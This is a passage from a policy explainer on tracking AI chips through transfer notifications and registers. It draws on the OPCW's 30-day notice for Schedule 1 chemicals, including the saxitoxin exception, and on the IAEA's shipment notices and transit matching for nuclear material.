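# Advance notification of transfers of controlled chemicals and nuclear material as a model for AI chips

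## What is a transfer notification, and why consider one for AI chips?

A transfer notification is a notice to an authority that a controlled item is changing location, owner or holder. Governments already send such notices for dangerous chemicals and nuclear material, and since 2023 researchers have proposed similar reporting for AI chips. An international agreement that limits or monitors AI computing requires knowing where the chips are. A government could declare all its chips on the day it joins, but the declaration would start to go out of date as soon as any chips left a data center.

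The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Member states must notify the OPCW 30 days before they send one another any chemical on Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list. Schedule 1 chemicals have "very limited, if any, uses for peaceful purposes" (OPCW, *Controlled Chemicals*).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and bookkeeping to check that states do not turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement puts all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA verification and must tell the agency about larger shipments abroad before they are packed.

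### Stock and flow

The bookkeeping behind any such system rests on one identity:

stock now = stock before + receipts − shipments

Suppose a data center declares 10,000 chips on 1 January, receives 2,000 in March and sells 500 in May. Its stock in June should be 10,000 + 2,000 − 500 = 11,500. If an inspector counts 11,300, 200 chips are unaccounted for. The operator may have sold them secretly, or may have thrown out broken ones without recording it, so the register also needs an entry for destroyed chips. Across all sites worldwide, receipts and shipments cancel out, apart from chips in transit, and the total changes only when chips are made or destroyed.

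The US government's records lack one of these terms. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, can learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips exporters have sent to a customer in total, but not how many the customer still has. In these records, a firm that received 10,000 chips and resold 4,000 looks the same as one that kept all 10,000.

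The identity also carries any error in the opening stock forward indefinitely. If a state leaves 5,000 chips out of its first declaration, perfect reporting of every later transfer will not reveal them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The facilities Epoch identified house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. So nobody could work out the opening stock today from public sources. But the paper also concludes that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility and never leaves the system, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

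### Four instruments that look alike

An authority can get its numbers in several ways, and a newcomer to the subject will easily confuse them.

| Instrument | Who acts | When | Can the authority stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | The sender or its government, sometimes the receiver too | A set time before the transfer | Not through the notice itself, though it gains time to ask questions or inspect |
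| After-the-fact report | The sender, the receiver or both | By a fixed date after the transfer | No |
| Licence or prior consent | The sender applies, and an authority or supplier decides | Before the transfer | Yes |
| Periodic inventory declaration | Whoever holds the items | At regular intervals, whether or not anything has moved | No |

If the authority never answers an advance notification, the sender may still ship once the notice period ends, unless some other rule forbids it, whereas a licence or consent rule makes the sender wait for approval. US law uses both notifications and licences for chips. Exporters file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave and receive a number that proves they filed, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Under a Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license the export of chips below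 a certain performance level to buyers in China.

A report made after a transfer comes too late for an authority to intervene, but it describes something that has happened. Senders cancel, delay and split shipments after giving notice. An authority that wants accurate records therefore needs to be told what arrived, even if it had 30 days' warning of what the sender planned to ship.

An inventory declaration states what chips a site holds on a particular day, but not how they got there. BIS requires one twice a year from foreign data centers it has approved in advance to receive chips. A site could lend out a thousand chips in February and get them back by June, and its two declarations would still match. But a count of the chips actually on site is the only one of the four instruments that can expose a transfer neither party reported, so the instruments work better together.

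### Why both ends should report

If only one party reports a transfer, the authority has to rely on that party's honesty. A seller who wants to divert 1,000 chips can report a sale to a reputable customer and ship them elsewhere, and a buyer who wants a hidden stockpile can leave a delivery unreported. If the seller and buyer report to the authority separately, either lie leaves one report without a match.

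Suppose a distributor reports shipping 1,000 chips to a data center, but the data center reports receiving 800. The authority then knows which shipment to investigate and whom to contact, though not yet whether either report is wrong or the other 200 chips were stolen. Comparing reports also catches honest errors, since two companies will rarely make the same mistake about the same shipment. The IAEA pairs reported shipments with reported receipts in this way, a process it calls transit matching.

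Two reports of a transfer are worth much more than one, but only if someone occasionally inspects the goods. The sender and recipient may lie together, or a genuine receipt may cover fake goods. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers, which did not work but carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Every document in such a case could match. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness on their own and useful mainly against less skilled smugglers, and they want inspectors to test that the equipment runs.

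### AI chips and total processing performance

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running large AI models, and is usually delivered inside a server or rack. Examples include Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2024). Operators network these chips into clusters. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that a cluster's capability depends much more on its total computing power than on the power of any single chip. A register that recorded only the number of chips would not distinguish a thousand old chips from a thousand new ones.

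US export rules weigh chips by total processing performance (TPP). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, glosses it as the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The official definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), adds a correction for the length of the numbers:

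TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because industry datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Counted that way, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest class of chips in the 2025 rule begins at a TPP of 4,800 (or lower, for chips that pack their performance into a small area).

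TPP can also be summed across chips, so it could be used to set thresholds. A rule the US is preparing would apply to foreign data centers above 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*.

### Who has proposed a chip register, and why

The idea dates to at least 2023, when *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early version as part of a scheme to verify rules on large training runs. Each chip would keep a log of its work, and a verifier would pick chips at random and ask their owners to account for the logs. This requires a complete list of chips, because an unlisted chip could never be picked. The paper therefore proposes a "chip directory" of owners, which an international consortium of governments would oversee, much as the IAEA runs inspections for its members. Custody of the chips would pass from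 the factory through packaging to the final owner, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would be updated whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip, and a large reported loss could trigger an investigation.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasized having producers, sellers and resellers report transfers, so that governments could follow the "flow and stock" of new chips. Both papers considered this feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or finer, and a country would have had great trouble making untracked "ghost chips" near the state of the art. The 2024 paper also raised concerns about buyers' privacy and suggested limiting the reporting requirement to certain chips or volumes.

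Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a policy research group, asked what the United States could do alone. Registration at manufacture looked easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the government would deal with only two or three firms. Transfer reports looked much harder, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the attempt as overreach. That objection is weaker against a register that the states concerned have agreed to and can all use, which is one argument for a treaty.

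Most of the later proposals attach the register to an international agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of treaty and verification measures and found a registry of chip locations in seven. The designs are similar for new chips. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers would report production and sales to an international body, and inspectors would check the entries against customs papers and large cloud companies' purchase data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts more narrowly, with a register for the United States and its allies that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction and keep it from customers who should not have it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such a chain of custody "analogous to nuclear material accountancy".

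Chips already in use need different treatment, because nobody has tracked them from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors work backwards through several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, perhaps by spot-checking samples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urged governments to begin before any treaty exists, for instance by tracking the resale of H100s during 2025, since existing chips lack sophisticated on-chip verification mechanisms.

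Sources disagree about how hard it would be to fill such a register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats chip companies as fully capable of tracking and reporting their transfers. Avellar and Grunewald think that following the whole paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible", because beyond a few big distributors there are many small resellers in many countries. These judgements are partly about different tasks. An auditor who reconstructs a chip's history afterwards has to get files from each company that handled it, whereas under a reporting duty each holder would report its own step at the time. The duty would still have to reach the small resellers, and it is not clear that it would.

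Public reporting up to late November 2026 shows no international body that receives notices of AI chip transfers. The nearest recent steps have other purposes. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against theft and smuggling, but does not mention shipment notices. VOA also reports that the United States and China have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel was not yet operational and would not cover hardware.

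### Where the comparison with chemicals and uranium breaks down

Chips are mass-market goods. Relatively few industrial facilities use Schedule 1 chemicals, and no member state may possess more than one tonne of them in total, according to the OPCW, while one AI company's "Colossus" fleet alone had some 230,000 chips in June 2025, according to IFP. Chips, unlike nerve agents, can also be used from another continent. A customer can rent one over the internet, and a transfer notice will not record this because nothing has moved. The US government has already faced this problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third-country data centers. In one respect, though, chips are easier to track than uranium. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, but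 chips can be counted and have serial numbers, and some can prove their identity electronically. A trusted server can then time a chip's reply and calculate its maximum distance. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly but note that it offers little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored before installation, which is the stage a transfer notice covers.

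## How does the 30-day notice for Schedule 1 chemicals work?

Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the text in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Paragraphs 1 to 6 of Part VI cover transfers, including the 30-day notice. The notice is one of several restrictions and makes little sense without the others.

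### Where a Schedule 1 chemical may go

A member state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member state. The Convention has 193 members, and the four states outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). The chemical must be for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and its type and amount must be limited to what those purposes justify. Protective purposes include testing protective equipment and chemical alarms.

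The receiving state may not send the chemical on to a third state, though the wording seems to allow returning it to the country it came from. This ban makes bookkeeping much simpler for the OPCW, which never has to follow a consignment through resellers in different countries.

The sending and receiving governments must both notify the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, "not less than 30 days before any transfer". Paragraph 5, which sets this duty, has no minimum quantity and does not specify what the notice should contain. Paragraph 6 is more detailed about the annual declaration. Within 90 days of the end of each year, a state must declare every Schedule 1 chemical it sent or received, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer. The OPCW should therefore receive four reports of every transfer, one from each government beforehand and one from each afterwards.

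A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and it may acquire no more than one tonne a year through production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks. A state that makes 700 kilograms and imports 400 in the same year has broken the yearly limit, but an inspector who knew only about its production would not notice. Exports reduce what the sender holds but do not restore any of its yearly allowance.

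Actual trade is far below these limits. According to the OPCW, all the Schedule 1 chemicals transferred between countries in 2017 weighed 0.29915 grams, less than one three-millionth of what one country may hold. The OPCW needs records of transfers because of the ceiling, but at this scale it mainly learns from the notices who is acquiring these substances and for what purpose.

Part VI regulates production by small laboratories much less strictly than it regulates transfers. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes is exempt from the declarations and inspections that apply to larger producers. But before it can send even one milligram abroad, the governments of both countries must give 30 days' notice. In a year, one exempt laboratory could legally make over 300 times the total amount declared in cross-border transfers worldwide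 in 2017.

### One consignment, from laboratory to OPCW

The Convention binds governments, so each government needs a law that makes its own companies report. The Convention entered into force in April 1997, but the US requirement to give advance notice of exports took effect only on 18 May 1999, according to vLex's *Export administration regulations* (1999). Exporters also had to report their 1997 and 1998 shipments retroactively.

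The current US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, requires a firm to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 45 calendar days before it exports or imports any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical. For example, if an American laboratory plans to send 10 milligrams of ricin, a toxin used in biomedical research, to a laboratory in Germany on 1 June, it must notify BIS by 17 April.

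By 17 April, the American laboratory must send BIS a letter by fax, post or courier. The letter identifies the chemical and states the quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose, and the names and street addresses of the exporter and importer. BIS replies with the earliest date after which the laboratory may ship the chemical. The US government then has until 2 May to notify the OPCW. Germany has the same deadline, so the German laboratory must have told its own authorities by then.

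If the chemical requires an export licence, the American laboratory must apply for one separately, because the notice does not count as an application. It applies to the Commerce Department or the State Department, depending on the chemical, and may send the notice before or after applying. If the licence is granted, the ricin can leave on 1 June. The following year the laboratory reports the completed export, and the US government includes it in its annual declaration to the OPCW.

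The extra 15 days give BIS time to process the letter and pass the information on. Governments may need this margin because they classify much of what they send the OPCW in The Hague, and the OPCW noted that classified declarations often travelled by diplomatic pouch, which could take several weeks. A government using the pouch would have to send its 30-day notice well before the deadline. The OPCW has offered a secure electronic channel since 2014, but only 66 member states had registered users by the end of 2024, according to the OPCW (2025).

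The US notice requirement also covers trading companies and facilities that do not have to declare their production. OPCW inspectors do not routinely visit these places, so the notice and the annual report may be the only information the OPCW gets about them.

### What the OPCW can do with a notice

Part VI gives the OPCW no power to refuse a transfer, and the two governments do not have to wait for a reply. In the ricin example, only a national government could stop the shipment, by denying a licence. The 30-day rule is therefore strictly an advance notification. Countries that require licences also have a separate system of prior consent.

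The Secretariat can still use the 30 days to check that both governments have reported the same transfer and that the treaty allows its stated purpose, and to ask either government about anything that looks wrong. Later it can compare the notices with the annual declarations, which should show whether the planned transfer took place and in what quantity.

Inspections provide a further check, though not for every recipient. States had declared 28 Schedule 1 facilities by the end of 2024, and the OPCW inspected 11 of them that year. At some of these sites, the inspectors' task explicitly includes checking that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. But a small research laboratory that receives a few milligrams may be exempt from routine inspection. If another member state suspected a serious violation there, it could request a challenge inspection under the treaty. No state requested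 one in 2024.

### The saxitoxin exception

Within about a year of the treaty's entry into force, the 30-day rule had caused problems with saxitoxin, a nerve poison made by certain marine plankton. Shellfish accumulate it as they filter seawater, and people who eat them can die of paralytic shellfish poisoning. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1 because of its military past. The US Army isolated it in the 1950s and apparently loaded it into darts for rifle cartridges, according to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014). During the treaty negotiations, some delegates thought it would fit better on Schedule 2, where its transfers would have needed no advance notice.

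Public health laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin to test shellfish for the poison. In 1998 the only internationally accepted test used mice, and laboratories calibrated it with pure saxitoxin. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) describes one supplier that shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms.

Before the notice rule applied, a laboratory could get new supplies within days. By September 1998, when the OPCW brought scientists and officials together to discuss the problem, delivery could take as long as six or eight weeks. Nobody could predict when or where toxic plankton would bloom, so a laboratory might run short just when it had the most shellfish to test. The delays also hampered the distribution of test kits and hurt exporters, who could not sell shellfish abroad without safety certificates.

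National procedures are a likely reason the delay is six or eight weeks rather than 30 days, though the seminar's report does not break it down. Firms have to notify their government before the government can notify the OPCW, and the 45 days in the current US rule already come to nearly six and a half weeks.

Thirteen of the scientists signed a statement that began, "The 30 day notification period puts at risk human lives." They came from ten countries and a UNESCO commission, and they suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams could meet urgent research and health needs. The report gives evidence of a risk to lives but mentions no death caused by a late delivery. It also does not discuss whether laboratories could have kept bigger reserves. Still, the quantities were so small that the delay had little obvious benefit. In its own summary, the OPCW said they posed no risk to the Convention's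 purpose.

The Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller decision-making body, already had the issue on its agenda. The seminar was meant to inform the Council and did not consider specific proposals. The outcome was a new paragraph, 5bis. If a state sends 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, the sending and receiving governments need only notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

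Neither the seminar's report nor the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) names the government that proposed the change or describes how the members adopted it. The OPCW says that the change entered into force on 31 October 1999 and that Finland, the first country to report changing its own law to match, timed its legislation for the same day. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade lists 9 March 2000 instead. The OPCW's date seems more reliable, because its January 2000 note already treats the change as in force.

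The saxitoxin exception ended the waiting period, but both governments still report each shipment and include it in their annual declarations. The OPCW gets the same records as before, but it no longer has the chance to ask questions before the saxitoxin leaves. US firms now give BIS 3 days' warning of these shipments instead of 45.

The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because saxitoxin for research still needs 30 days' notice. Some of them also depended on saxitoxin labelled with radioactive tritium. Supplies of this had stopped except in countries able to purify their own, and some research on antidotes had stopped too. A delay alone would not explain the loss of supplies. The seminar's report gives no reason, but one possible cause is the ban on retransfer, which would prevent a company from importing saxitoxin, labelling it and exporting the product to a third country.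 If that was the cause, paragraph 5bis did not address it.

The treaty's negotiators set the same notice period for every chemical on Schedule 1, whatever the amount or urgency. Fixing this problem for shipments of 5 milligrams or less took two and a half years from the treaty's entry into force, and governments then had to update their national laws. An agreement on AI chips could repeat the mistake if it made a data center wait as long to replace broken hardware as to receive its first 10,000 chips.

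### Schedules 2 and 3: bulk trade and yearly totals

The Convention treats chemicals with large commercial markets differently. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rautenbach and Kumar) sets out the rules for all three schedules. The trade figures in the last row come from the OPCW.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, ricin | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Phosgene, used in making plastics |
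| Can members send it to non-members? | No | No, since April 2000 (with exceptions for some dilute mixtures and consumer goods) | Yes, if the receiving state certifies the end use |
| Notice before a transfer | 30 days, from both states | None | None |
| Report after a transfer | Yearly, listing each transfer | Mainly yearly national totals for each partner country | Yearly national totals for each partner country |
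| Limit on quantity | One tonne held, one tonne acquired per year | No general limit on transfers | No general limit on transfers |
| Declared trade in 2017 | 0.3 grams | About 10,200 tonnes | About 442,300 tonnes |

To produce a national total, a government has to collect figures from many companies and add them up. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year for all its chemical declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW then compares the exports one country declares with the imports the other declares. It records a discrepancy if the two figures differ by more than a threshold set for that chemical.

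Most of the larger transfers fail this test. In the declarations for 2017, the OPCW found discrepancies in 546 of 829 transfers above the threshold (66%), and in those for 2023 it found them in 567 of 807 (70%), involving 89 countries. Since states report totals, a "transfer" in these counts is probably a whole year's trade in one chemical between two countries, so an error by one company could make the entire total count as a discrepancy.

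In a chapter written for the OPCW, Rautenbach and Kumar list several possible causes of mismatches, all of them innocent. Some countries lack the laws to collect the data, and some traders and customs officers do not know about the requirement. Governments disagree about how to count mixtures, and clerks make mistakes or confuse units of weight. The OPCW adds that mismatches can also arise when two countries file the same chemical under different registry numbers or when declarations are late.

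Two countries' annual declarations can disagree even when both report correctly. Suppose an exporter ships 100 tonnes on 20 December and the cargo arrives on 10 January. The exporting country declares 100 tonnes for the first year and the importing country declares none. In the second year, the importing country declares 100 tonnes and the exporting country declares none, so a single shipment creates a discrepancy in both years. If countries reported each shipment separately, with its own reference number, the OPCW could match the departure to the arrival even when they fell in different years.

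Governments have also disagreed about what counts as an import. In 2008 the member states agreed that, for these declarations, imports and exports mean the physical movement of chemicals into or out of a country's territory, excluding transit. The OPCW has since worked with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own customs codes, and 33 of them had one from 2017. When two governments' figures do not match, the Secretariat writes to both and encourages them to resolve the discrepancy. Each discrepancy now has an identification key, so officials can discuss it without mentioning classified information. Despite these measures, the discrepancy rate did not fall between 2017 and 2023.

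### How well Schedule 1 reports match

The figures for Schedule 1 look far better. States declared six transfers for 2017, and the sending and receiving states had both notified the OPCW of every one. For 2023 they declared 29 transfers, involving 17 states. The OPCW reports that both states had notified and declared 28 of these, while only the receiving state had notified and declared the other. If the treaty had placed the duty on senders alone, the OPCW would have had no record of that transfer. The OPCW gives no reason for the rise from six to 29, though member states added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time in 2019.

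The 30-day notice may help governments' records agree, since it makes both record the same planned transfer before it happens. But it should not get credit for the whole difference between 97% agreement for Schedule 1 and 30% for the larger flows of Schedules 2 and 3, and these figures cannot show how much it helps. The 97% measures whether both governments reported a transfer, while the 30% measures whether their quantities were close enough. Schedule 1 also involves only a handful of tiny consignments between specialist laboratories, each reported individually, and officials could probably reconcile 29 of those a year without advance notice.

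The OPCW reports whether both governments gave notice of a transfer, but not how many notices came less than 30 days before it. Annual declarations, which cover all three schedules, are often late. Of the 102 states that submitted them for 2023, 76 met the deadline, compared with 75 of 90 for 2017.

Matching also cannot reveal a transfer that neither government reported. Six transfers in 2017 is surprisingly few, given that more than 30 countries were testing shellfish for saxitoxin two decades earlier. Some small parcels may have crossed borders without anyone telling the OPCW, although laboratories may also have had stocks or bought from domestic suppliers, and the mouse test had become less common by 2017.

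## How are nuclear shipments between countries notified to the IAEA?

The OPCW had 29 Schedule 1 transfers to reconcile for 2023. The IAEA receives about 500,000 records of nuclear transfers a year, within and between countries, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The rules for transfers between countries are in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which states model their comprehensive safeguards agreements. Paragraph 12 sets out the basic duty to notify the agency of exports, and paragraphs 91 to 97 give the details.

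Governments tell the IAEA about a large shipment twice, in a notice beforehand and in an accounting report afterwards. Smaller shipments need only the accounting report. The IAEA (2016) explains in its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* that the notices "are not accounting reports". The notices are meant to give inspectors time to check the material before it leaves, if they choose to.

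### Notices from both governments

The exporting government must notify the IAEA after the buyer and seller conclude their contract, and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. This applies to shipments above one effective kilogram, and to smaller ones that together exceed that amount within three months. The effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. The importing government must notify the IAEA as early as it can, and no later than the date it takes responsibility for the material.

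| | Export notice | Import notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Normally two weeks before packing | As early as possible, and no later than the handover of responsibility |
| Material | Identity and, if possible, expected quantity and composition, plus the material balance area it will leave | Identity and, if possible, expected quantity and composition |
| Places and dates | Destination country, place and date of packing, approximate dates of dispatch and arrival | Expected arrival date, delivery location, planned date of unpacking |
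| Handover | Where responsibility passes to the importing state, and the probable date | The same |
| What inspectors may do | Identify and measure the material before it leaves, and seal it once packed | Identify and measure the material when the recipient unpacks it |

A material balance area is a zone, often all or part of a plant, where the operator can measure the stock and everything that enters or leaves. By naming the area, the exporter tells the IAEA which account the material will come out of.

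The notice period for nuclear shipments ends when the material is packed, whereas the OPCW's 30 days end at the transfer itself. Exporters pack nuclear material in special outer containers, and the IAEA warns that reopening these for an inspection would significantly delay the shipment. It advises exporters to state the last date on which inspectors can identify the material. A notice sent a month before departure but a day after packing would be of little use to an inspector who wanted to measure the fuel. Notice of AI chip shipments would likewise have to arrive before the seller crates the servers if inspectors want to switch them on and test them.

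Paragraph 91 sets out which government is responsible for nuclear material in transit. The exporting and importing states agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other, which can be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. One of the two is therefore always responsible for the material, and countries it merely passes through are not. When the importing state takes over responsibility, the IAEA ends safeguards on the material under the exporter's agreement. The agency must keep a record of each transfer and of any safeguards it applies in the new country.

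### Why the IAEA may not hold up a shipment

Under paragraph 93, the transfer "shall not be delayed in any way" by anything the IAEA does or considers doing in response to the notice, so the fuel can leave even if inspectors don't arrive in time. Paragraph 96 applies the same rule to unpacking.

INFCIRC/153 does not explain why states insisted on this, but other paragraphs suggest a reason. Paragraph 4 requires the IAEA to avoid hampering economic development and international cooperation, including the international exchange of nuclear material. Paragraph 87 requires inspectors to avoid delaying the construction or operation of nuclear facilities. Authority to hold shipments would have been hard to reconcile with either paragraph, and would have turned the notice into something close to a licence. Power stations need their fuel on time, so a government that gave the IAEA this authority would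 have had to trust it not to interrupt the country's electricity supply.

The IAEA may inspect a shipment that a government has notified. With only 24 hours' warning, its inspectors may enter the place where the exporter will pack the material or the importer will receive it. If the government gives two weeks' notice, the agency therefore has up to 13 days to decide whether to inspect. If it decides not to, or cannot send anyone in time, inspectors can still check the material at unpacking or during a later routine inspection, because the receiving country is usually also under safeguards.

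The clause is harder to defend when an inspector finds something wrong. If the containers at the plant hold less uranium than the notice stated, the IAEA can demand an explanation, but it cannot use the notice as grounds for keeping the containers there. It would have to turn to its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee its work. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take action that is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The Board could perhaps use this power to ask a government to hold a suspicious cargo, but it would have to decide within days.

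Missing an inspection also matters more when the material is going to a country where the IAEA has no right to inspect, because the agency can then measure the material only when it leaves. A treaty on AI chips that copied the no-delay clause would have the same weakness if members could still sell chips to non-members.

### One fuel shipment, from contract to matching

Suppose a plant in South Korea sells fuel to a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The fuel contains 25 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, which comes to 40 effective kilograms, well above the threshold. The companies sign the contract in January, and the plant plans to pack the fuel on 1 June.

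South Korea must normally notify the IAEA by 18 May. In the notice, it describes the fuel, identifies the plant's material balance area, and gives the UAE as the destination and 1 June as the packing date. It also states that the ship will leave around 10 June and arrive around 5 July, and that the UAE will take responsibility when the cargo is unloaded at its port.

The IAEA decides to inspect the fuel, and on 30 May it tells South Korea that inspectors will arrive the next day. They count the fuel assemblies, measure some of them, and return to seal the containers once the fuel is packed. If the seals are intact when the fuel arrives, the agency has good reason to believe the contents are still what its inspectors checked.

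The UAE must send its own notice by 5 July. The notice gives the power station as the delivery location and 12 July as the unpacking date, so that inspectors can be there to check the seals and the fuel. The IAEA then has notices of the same shipment from two governments, though neither proves that the fuel has arrived.

Each government must send the IAEA an accounting report, called an inventory change report, within 30 days after the end of the month in which nuclear material entered or left one of its material balance areas. If South Korea records a fuel export to the UAE in June and the UAE records the import in July, their reports are due by 30 July and 30 August respectively. Each report lists the fuel batch by batch, with the date of the change and the sending and receiving areas or parties.

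Only then can the IAEA match the two entries and close the case. If both governments use all the time they are allowed, this happens more than 11 weeks after the ship left. If the IAEA relied on accounting reports alone, a missing consignment could go unnoticed for most of that period. Because of the notices, it knows the fuel should arrive around 5 July and can start asking questions if it does not.

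If the buyer cancels the order in late May, South Korea will have given notice of a shipment that never takes place. The IAEA asks governments to report cancellations and postponements, and says that if they don't, it will probably write to ask why no inventory change followed. It also recommends giving each notice a reference number and numbering any amendments, so that its staff can tell a revised plan from a second shipment.

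### How well the reports match

In transit matching, software pairs the shipments and receipts it can, and staff work through the rest by hand. The IAEA and Gilligan and colleagues both report that the software could match only about 25% of transfers between countries in 2016. For transfers within countries, the IAEA's guide gives 75%, while Gilligan and colleagues give 95%.

The 25% is the share of records that software can match automatically. Staff may find matches for many of the rest, so the figure does not measure honesty and should not be compared with the OPCW's 30% agreement for Schedules 2 and 3. If only a tenth of the 500,000 transfer records concerned trade between countries, staff would still have 37,500 records to match by hand each year.

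Domestic transfers probably match more easily because the shipment and receipt entries pass through the same national authority, which can compare them before it reports to the IAEA. In one method described in the IAEA's guide, the authority gives each shipment a transaction number, which the recipient must quote, and the authority's computer raises a warning if no receipt with that number appears. INFCIRC/153 does not require two countries to share such a number.

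Most of the known causes of failed matches are clerical:

- **Batches.** The software looks for the same batch name and quantity at both ends. A plant that receives two batches and books them as one, under a new name, defeats it.
- **Measurements.** The recipient weighs the material and reports its own figure instead of the sender's. The Department of Energy (2016), in slides for American nuclear companies, adds that US rules allow firms to report an average enrichment, which may differ from the figure at the other end.
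- **Changes of plan.** The sender cancels or redirects a shipment, or the recipient gets only part of it.
- **Classification.** The importing country reports uranium as fully safeguarded material, while the exporting country treated it as an earlier-stage product and left it out of its inventory change report.
- **Voluntary reports.** The nuclear-weapon states report many of their transfers voluntarily, so one government may report a transfer that its partner does not.

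Gilligan and colleagues describe a workshop at which officials from the IAEA, the European nuclear authority Euratom and three countries practised handling difficult cases. In one, an imaginary state called Neptune reports an export, then learns two weeks later that the ship had mechanical trouble and returned with its cargo. Neptune's report was accurate when it was sent, but the IAEA now has a record of a shipment with no matching receipt. Unless Neptune corrects its accounts, they will omit material that is in one of its own ports. In another case, Neptune has entered the code of a foreign plant that no longer operates.

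Late reports also cause trouble, and governments can delay them by trying to make them accurate. According to the Department of Energy, US policy is to reconcile companies' figures before sending them to the IAEA, which can make the reports late. Euratom sets an earlier deadline for companies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005), nuclear operators normally had to report inventory changes within 15 days of the end of the month, which left time for checks before the IAEA's 30-day limit.

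The IAEA sends governments lists of unmatched transfers, both shipments without receipts and receipts without shipments, in quarterly Import Communications and in Semi-Annual Statements. Since 1985 it has left very small transfers, such as those of up to 16 grams of plutonium, off the statements, although both governments must still report them. It would take at least 500 such shipments to move 8 kilograms, the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

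Gilligan and colleagues urge governments not to accept unmatched transfers that remain unresolved for "months, years, or even decades". The longer a case stays open, the harder it is to resolve, because staff leave and records disappear. A backlog of clerical errors can also hide a real diversion. The diversion would first appear as one more shipment without a receipt, and an analyst would have little reason to single it out from hundreds of others caused by mistyped batch names.

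Matching shipments to receipts still matters to the IAEA's conclusions. In a 2017 paper published by the think tank FDD, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, includes it among the checks that together provide high confidence that a plant has not diverted a bomb's worth of material. If a shipment out of the plant has no matching receipt elsewhere, the operator's books don't establish where the material went, even if they agree with its stock.

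### The IAEA's advice on reporting

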